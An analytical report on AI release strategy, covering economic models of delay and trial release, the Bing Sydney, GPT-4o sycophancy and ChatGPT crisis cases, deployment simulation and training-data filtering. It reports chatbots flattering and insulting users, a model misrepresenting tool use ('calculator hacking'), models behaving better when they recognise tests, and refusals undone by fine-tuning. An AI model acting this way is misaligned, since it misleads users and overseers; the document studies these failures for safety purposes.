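The debate over when to release a risky technology is older than chatbots, and the best-known statement of the difficulty comes from David Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980). Collingridge wrote of young technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people know what harm a technology does, they have arranged their work and habits around it, and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed and resist control.

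Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both strategies. A developer that keeps a system in the laboratory can still change anything but may not know what to change, and learning this by releasing the system may come too late. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can later reverse or correct, as he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. For AI, this favours hosted models over downloadable weights. Even a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw over time, because users who depend on it, such as a hospital that has reorganised its records around it, will object even though the company can still switch it off quickly.

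The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more confident about learning from mistakes. His *Anticipation versus Resilience* distinguishes anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers that people have imagined, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers after they appear. Banning a drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can quickly invent drugs for new diseases provides resilience. He thought anticipation was better only if people know what will go wrong, when, and how to prevent it, and then act on that knowledge. They seldom know all that, and they can't become resilient without some practice at coping with trouble.

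Wildavsky's argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988) is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but his conditions for doing so seem too strict. Someone may have no idea when or how a disaster will come and still be sure that nobody would recover from it, and poor foresight is a good reason to rely on recovery only if recovery is possible.

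### The value of keeping a choice open

The economics paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows how to measure the value of caution when deciding whether to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that can release a system now or in a year.

Suppose that an early release earns 10 in the first year. After that, there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and worth 100, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and worth −150. Releasing it now and permanently is worth 10 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 35, so by an ordinary expected-value calculation the developer should release it. But if the developer will know in a year whether the system is safe, it can wait and release the system only if it is. Waiting gives up the 10 and is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70.

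The *quasi-option value* is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here it is 45, because waiting a year is worth 70 if the developer learns from it and only 25 if it doesn't. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says such a value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. If the developer could withdraw a harmful system after the first year without loss, releasing now would be worth 80 and there would be no reason to wait. Releasing now would also be better if the developer learned nothing from a year in the laboratory, since it would be worth 35, compared with 25 for waiting.

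The last case matters most for AI. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Economists who study AI now disagree about this assumption.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

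Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one slightly lowers the probability. If the initial probability is μ and a coming disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year, then after t years without a disaster the probability that one is still coming is μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ). In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ is 20% and a disaster that is coming takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

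A sector should switch to a new technology when the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The best path is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and faster later, with the least dangerous sectors switching first. In one example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that switch cannot go back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

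If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The model's most surprising result is that faster growth can call for slower adoption. A faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little of its total benefit because so much of that benefit lies in the distant future. The model's formula implies that the safest sectors should start sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but that the most dangerous ones should wait longer. When the damage in a sector is smaller than its output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies wider use.

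Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sector-specific taxes would correct this, but a regulator may not know enough to set them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can still improve on no regulation. It lets sectors with low potential damage choose freely whether to adopt and bars the others from adopting until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement unrelated to isolated computers.

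The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a sound basis for planning because they depend on invented values. The model's assumption about learning deserves more attention. In the model, evidence of disaster arrives at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might teach more or might raise the risk. If a harm appears only once millions of people use a system, ten years of laboratory use without incident provide little evidence about it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, also assumes that waiting produces safety knowledge.

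### Learning by releasing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changed that assumption and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. His model has two periods. In each, full adoption of AI brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering in the first period that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

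Suppose that in each period AI brings a benefit of b = 1 and, if it proves harmful, damage of d = 4. The chance of harm is 26%, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, each period of full adoption is worth 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so society should not adopt AI. But if adoption is reversible, society can adopt fully in the first period and continue only if no harm appears, which is worth about −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 1 = 0.63. Mild pessimism about AI is then no reason to wait, though someone pessimistic enough should still reject it altogether.

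If adoption can't be undone, the best choice depends on what society would have done without learning. Optimists, who would have adopted AI anyway, should hold some of it back until they know more. Mild pessimists, who would have refused it, may now want to try some. With the same numbers, the best first step is to adopt AI in a little under half the economy. Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the alternative, in which evidence comes without adoption. Lab learning is never a reason to speed up adoption, and it is a reason for optimists to delay when adoption is irreversible.

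The right model depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a model writes a convincing school essay, but they will have trouble finding out there whether pupils stop trying, or whether a personal tutor helps them learn more after a few years. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works better where test conditions closely match real use, as is common with drugs and many physical products.

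Gans's case for speed also depends on harms appearing soon after release. A system that behaves well for years and then fails badly would show no harm in the first period, so full adoption would reassure everyone. Gans was mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which his model suits better than catastrophes.

### Trials, approval and liability

Neither model treats a small trial as a separate choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) does, for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. It shows that uncertainty can justify waiting but also a cheap pilot, because a company that only waits learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own offices.

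*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) applies a similar idea to public safety. In its model, a developer can give a system to a limited number of users in the first period and decide in the second whether to release it to everyone. Harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users. The chance that a trial with m users produces useful information is (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make it certain and α is below 1, so the first few users raise that chance much more than the last few. If κ were the whole population and α were 0.5, a trial with 1% of people would have a 10% chance of producing the information.

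An unregulated developer will release too much, because it ignores most of the harm to outsiders and is more optimistic than society about how large that harm is. Making it pay for the damage is the textbook remedy, and it works if everybody agrees about the risk. But a developer that sincerely expects no damage expects to pay nothing, so this won't deter it. A tax in advance could correct for its optimism if the regulator knew its true beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should limit the size of a trial release, then use the results to decide whether to approve the system or have it withdrawn, which gives the best possible outcome in their model.

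The conclusion depends on how the model is set up. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in an earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. The 2026 version also evaluates the outcome using the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that wrongly believes a harmless system is dangerous will block it, and this counts as a success in the model.

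If the first release cannot be reversed, their solution no longer includes a trial. The regulator permits systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight. This is a drastic simplification, because even if the first thousand users can't escape a fault, it is still worth discovering before the next million are exposed to it.

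### Speed limits and head starts

Real developers learn both from use and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in a model where a company can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company may know more than the regulator, and may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on expansion in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), studies a related idea, in which the regulator adjusts a quota as it becomes more or less optimistic about safety.

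A speed limit still allows the company to go slower. If it does so because it expects to learn something important, society can still stop at a low level if the news is bad. The limit is also the only one of these equally robust policies that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The theorem establishes only the form of the policy, so the regulator must still work out the cap from its own beliefs about the danger and then enforce it.

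As Scott Alexander reconstructed it, the case for going fast was that careful developers should save their pause for later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when this holds. Postponing the pause is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the harm from running the earlier models with less protection may outweigh the benefit. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, the developer should pause and learn first.

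For models that can find flaws in software, who gets access first may matter more. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. If every step took a week, the attacker would be ready after two weeks and the defender would ship after four. Giving both sides a faster model doesn't change the order in which they finish. Giving the defender a three-week head start does, because the defender still ships in week four but the attacker isn't ready until week five.

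Landolt and colleagues found that early access for defenders alone beat both public release and keeping the model from everyone. They took their estimates of attackers' and defenders' abilities from a panel of language models, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The advantage lasts only while attackers lack an equally good model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, accounts for this by including the chance that people obtain a substitute elsewhere.

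### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much the type of fault matters. Suppose a new model has a serious fault with probability 0.2, and releasing a faulty model to everyone does harm H. Private tests find half of such faults, and the developer repairs those faults. The expected harm from testing and then releasing the model to everyone is 0.2 × 0.5 × H = 0.1H.

Adding a trial with 1% of users that finds 90% of the remaining faults would cut the expected harm to 0.011H, about a ninth of its level without the trial. During the trial, a fault does 1% of the full harm, which contributes 0.1 × 0.01H = 0.001H. One in ten of the remaining faults gets through to the full release, which contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × H = 0.01H.

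The final assumption is a 0.001 chance of a different fault that causes a loss of 1,000H the first time the model is exposed to the outside world, whatever the scale of the release. This adds 0.001 × 1,000H = 1H to the expected loss.

| Policy | Expected harm, ordinary fault only | Expected harm with the rare fault added |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests, then full release | 0.1H | 1.1H |
| Private tests, 1% trial, then full release | 0.011H | 1.011H |
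| Withholding | 0 | 0, or 1H if the fault can act from inside the company |

The trial is still worth having, but it now removes only 8% of the expected harm. Better private tests that caught half of the rare faults would reduce expected harm by 0.5H, more than five times as much as the trial. Withholding the model avoids the rare fault, provided that the fault cannot cause harm through the company's own use of the model, but society loses whatever good the model would have done. If releasing it were worth 0.5H to society, the expected good would far exceed the expected harm without the rare fault, but would fall short of it with the fault.

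Small releases therefore help where harm grows with exposure, the developer can stop it, and the release reveals faults faster than it does damage. If a trial reaches a share s of users and finds a share p of the remaining faults, the expected ordinary harm is 0.1H × (s + 1 − p), which is an improvement only if p is greater than s. Under Gans's assumption that discovery is proportional to adoption, a 1% trial would find 1% of the faults and gain nothing. A trial of downloadable weights could also fail because nobody can limit it to 1% of users.

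Nobody knows these numbers. A developer can count the faults that its tests found but not those that everybody missed, so the "half" and the "90%" are guesses even for ordinary faults. Experience with earlier releases can improve those guesses, since missed faults often turn up later. The probability and harm of the rare fault are much harder to estimate. Even if all releases were alike, it would take about 3,000 in a row without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the chance per release was below 0.001. Yudkowsky's "first critical try" objection is that releases are not alike. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the rare fault would add only 0.01H to the expected harm, and the release worth 0.5H would again be justified.

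## What public use revealed that testing had not, 2023 to 2026

The case for early release depends on the factual claim that the public finds faults that a developer's own tests miss. By 2022, OpenAI had seen GPT-3's customers misuse the model in ways the company had not predicted. The surprises of the next three years mostly involved ordinary users, who weren't trying to misuse anything and were sometimes harmed.

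Well-known failures show why the tests missed a particular fault and whether a better private test might have caught it. We can't use them to estimate what share of faults testing misses, because faults that testers find before launch rarely make the news.

### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not yet public, and Microsoft had tested it seriously. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes extensive red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful answers. It began with GPT-4 itself in late summer 2022. Experts later attacked the chatbot over numerous rounds, while other testers looked for weaknesses without attacking it. Microsoft then opened a preview to people from a waiting list, to fix the problems they found before opening it to everyone.

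The Bing Chat preview began on 7 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat’s daily turn limit to 120* (2023). Within days, users were posting their arguments with the chatbot. The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft’s Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023) describes one in which it insisted that the year was 2022 and told a user who disagreed that they had "not been a good user". In an exchange with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney. According to GeekWire, Roose wrote that the conversation unsettled him so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

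Microsoft's explanation, published in *The new Bing & Edge* by 15 February, was that the model tended to copy the user's tone and, in chats of 15 or more questions, could lose track of which question it was answering. Two days later, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. It relaxed both limits over the following weeks.

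This repair was crude, since it left the model unchanged and ended most conversations before the fault was likely to appear. But it was quick and inconvenienced few people, because most found what they wanted within five turns and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. It most affected people who had enjoyed talking to Bing for up to two hours at a time, a use that Microsoft admitted it hadn't fully foreseen.

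Bing is weak evidence for Microsoft's conclusion that a product like this "can't be done solely in the lab". If 1% of ordinary chats reach 50 messages, then 300 unscripted chats by volunteers would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that long. Most long chats probably went well, so Microsoft might have needed a few thousand chats to see one go badly. It could easily have run that many, or simply asked a dozen employees to keep talking to Bing for an afternoon.

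Users had already found the fault. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, and on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user there posted on its support forum that the Sydney chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found the exchange still online three months later. Another user wrote that Microsoft should fix the bot completely or remove it. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that the employee answering on the forum seemed not to know what the complaint was about.

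Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some reports. His first statement is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), which reports that the company had spent months trying to remove aggressive replies dating back to November.

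HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn’t ready* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to move more slowly, partly because the chatbot might give inaccurate or unhinged answers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in effect that some prompts only turn up in real use. People in India had already typed some of these prompts, though his point may be true in general.

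Real users did find problems that the testers had missed, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect. But they found them during a trial in a few markets, and users in the wider launch mostly found the same ones again. Releasing a system to more people does little to help a developer that isn't reading its existing users' complaints.

Preview users had signed up for an unfinished product, though they had not agreed to be insulted by it, while Indian users apparently had no choice about taking part. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* reports that Microsoft at first denied having used GPT-4 there and later confirmed it. A *New Yorker* investigation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, adds that Microsoft had released the early version in India without completing a required safety review.

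The harm was mostly distress and embarrassment. But the transcripts stayed on the web, and developers train new models on text from the web, so later models have learned about Sydney. Mowshowitz considers this a permanent consequence of the Indian test. Microsoft could not withdraw what people had written about the chatbot, even though it could change the chatbot itself in an evening.

### The update that flattered its users

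In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. Besides complimenting users, it would confirm their doubts, feed their anger or encourage impulsive decisions.

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's automated tests of the model's skills and manner had generally looked good. It had also run safety tests, but those that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff had spent time chatting with the model. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and those users seemed to like it.

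The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward during reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on much the same evidence that had helped cause it. Suppose 100 people try a flattering model. Sixty enjoy it more than the old one, 35 notice no difference, and five receive terrible advice but are pleased with it. Every score goes up. With 10,000 people, the developer would reach the same wrong conclusion more confidently. In economic models of trial releases, a developer usually learns more as the number of users grows, but this is true only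 if the developer measures something the fault would affect.

Some staff who chatted with the model noticed that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Employees had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

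Such a test would not have been hard to write. A tester could show the model a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its responses. Better private testing would therefore almost certainly have found this fault. OpenAI employed people to notice such faults, and they had partly noticed this one.

Public use still revealed the problem quickly. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering model within about five days of its first appearance, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

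Five days is still a long time for a service with 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had acted on bad advice. Users had not agreed to take part. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It also plans to test some models on volunteers first. That would solve most of the consent problem, but people who sign up to test software may not be the ones most likely to ask a chatbot whether to leave their husband or stop taking their medication.

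### Users in crisis

Anyone who used the flattering version of GPT-4o for ten minutes might have noticed the problem. It is much harder for outsiders to notice when a model fails one distressed person after hundreds of messages, and ChatGPT had been public for almost three years before OpenAI published figures on how often people in crisis used it.

OpenAI had foreseen the general danger and, since early 2023, had trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to direct people towards help. In August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases", it acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that these safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. Bing's chatbot had failed in a different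 way, but its failure had already given developers good reason to test very long conversations.

On the day OpenAI published this, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued the company in San Francisco. He had died by suicide in April, and they alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death over months of conversation. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Other families brought similar suits that November. A complaint gives only one side's account, and it is very difficult to establish what part a chatbot played in someone's death. Raine died about two weeks before the flattering update, so that mistake alone does not explain these cases.

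OpenAI published the figures in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The last two columns of the table show the share of replies that met OpenAI's guidelines on new tests that used deliberately difficult conversations.

| Sign of distress | Weekly users | Messages | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
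| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% is over a million people a week, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) pointed out. Similarly, 0.07% is about 560,000. These people showed signs of distress, and some belong to more than one group. The figures don't measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped. Any service of that size will have many users in crisis, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether the chatbot makes crises more common. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially, because software that searches for something this rare will flag many people by mistake.

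The August version of GPT-5, already ChatGPT's default, met the guidelines in only about a quarter of the difficult test conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use was far lower. Still, with help from more than 170 clinicians, the company released a much better version on 3 October, seven weeks after the August one. The clinicians who rated the models' replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any such score can be.

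When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Delaying the launch to finish them would have left ChatGPT's users talking to GPT-4o for extra weeks, and OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. When millions of people already depend on a flawed model, holding back its successor can prolong the harm.

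Private testing could probably have found some of these faults before anyone was hurt. Clinicians could have written long, troubled test conversations in 2022, and developers could have guessed without a public launch that lonely people would confide in a machine that always answers, but the scale was harder to guess. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so even an excellent survey at launch would have gone out of date. OpenAI also based its hardest test conversations on real ones.

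A much smaller release could have revealed that the problem existed. At the October rates, about 15 people in a trial of 10,000 typical users would show signs of planning suicide each week. But finding them would have required searching very private conversations, and 15 people would be too few to show whether the chatbot was making anything worse.

People in this position probably could not consent to an experiment. A person having a psychotic episode can't weigh the terms of service, a 16-year-old is not an adult, and the families did not agree to anything. OpenAI repaired the model and has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for every new release, but if the families are right about what happened, these changes came too late for the people who died.

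### Replaying old conversations to a new model

All three cases suggest that realistic conversations matter more than public exposure itself. OpenAI has since developed Deployment Simulation, a method that tries to provide such conversations without public exposure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and remove details that identify the users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts or false claims about having used a tool. If 30 replies in 100,000 contain invented facts, the researchers forecast the same rate for the new model. A separate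 automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. After the launch, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Users never see the new model's replies, so a bad reply harms nobody. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and excluded business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

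In the paper's best-known result, the simulation method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases covered only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and only changes in the real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's older test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right (54%). In three of its six misses, it had found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change.

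With only 13 cases, 12 successes would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%, even if the cases were independent. A developer also can't know before the launch which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16. When the researchers included the other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users, accuracy on the large changes was 84%.

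The forecasts of how often each fault would occur were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a forecast of 10 in 100,000, the actual rate might typically be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better for 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially and worse for most of the others. The researchers finalized these forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the results.

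Some of the simulation's errors were large. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. Encouraging such reliance was one of the faults behind the October 2025 repairs. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

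Calculator hacking was also the method's main success at finding a new fault. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it when the researchers later replayed old conversations to that model, so OpenAI could have known about it before the launch. Williams and colleagues are cautious about this result because it concerns a single, fairly common fault that they already knew existed. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

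Replaying real conversations should particularly appeal to people who favour containment, because it weakens one of the main objections to private testing, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for traditional tests. But a model would also have little to gain from misbehaving in a replayed chat. If it were waiting for a chance to do something drastic, it would not find one in a request for a recipe, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do with wider access.

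Models that act on computers are harder to test this way, because the files and websites they used have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would risk the harms that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool responses. They tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff, whose daily use of new models also reveals faults. An AI judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the simulator lacked the extra material, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

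OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that answered a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a single occurrence might be catastrophic. OpenAI presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests, in which testers can look for such failures directly.

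The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation. In early experiments the researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating more, but the faults in this section are a reason for some caution about that finding. A replay of early 2025's chats would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery at once, if someone had set the grader or the audit to check for it. A replay would be less likely to show a model drawing someone into dependence over several weeks, because an older model wrote all the earlier replies and the user can't react to the new one.

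Supporters of early release can fairly point out that the method depends on data from early release. A company with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, has no customer conversations to replay. It could use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, but when Williams and colleagues tried this, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, which is useful but not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The company would also still be relying on someone else's release, because researchers collected WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for their conversations.

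But a developer that already has a public model can now learn about many of its next model's common faults without exposing anyone to them, which weakens the argument for releasing the next one just to see what happens. It still can't learn how people will behave once the model can do something new, because old conversations contain no requests for an ability that didn't exist. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

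## Restricted training data and unreleased models, 2022 to mid-2026

A developer can limit the damage from a fault before the public uses the model, either by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by keeping the finished model inside the company. Developers were already keeping strong models private in 2022, when Anthropic held back the first Claude and OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4.

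Critics of perfect containment had pointed out that the people containing an AI would need to hide information about humans from it, which is hopeless with a model that learns from human writing. Hiding one narrow subject, such as the biology behind weapons, is a much smaller task.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A language model's training data may contain hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so the developer uses a program to score each one by how dangerous it looks. The developer discards documents that score above a threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous papers but also more useful biology.

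Developers have to filter the data before training because knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous questions doesn't erase what it knows, and anyone who has the weights can usually undo the refusals with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text).

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could make a model durably ignorant of biology related to weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the training documents passed. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. In the milder version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used for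 training.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

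The filtered models also resisted learning the missing biology when researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of it. They did so for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one of those later safeguards but did not teach the filtered models the missing biology. This makes filtering useful for open-weight models, since honest users who retrain them can break other safeguards by accident.

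*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic, which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on four-option questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the other tests. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the score lost 2.9 of its 8.7 points above chance. If every answer was either recalled correctly or guessed at random, the model recalled about 12% of the answers without filtering and 8% with it. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment could hardly have shown a large effect, so it is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

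The same experiment showed how hard it is to recognise dangerous text. Chen and colleagues compared several filters on artificial examples that Claude had written. A large model given written instructions did best, but running it on all the data would have taken too much computation, so they combined it with a filter that needed less. The model they trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial examples.

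A more precise method of filtering removes individual words and phrases and keeps the rest of each document. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The method might, for example, remove "virus" from an article about influenza but keep it in one about computers. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical content instead. With word filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford could also still teach the word-filtered models to refuse medical questions, although one might expect a model to need some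 knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

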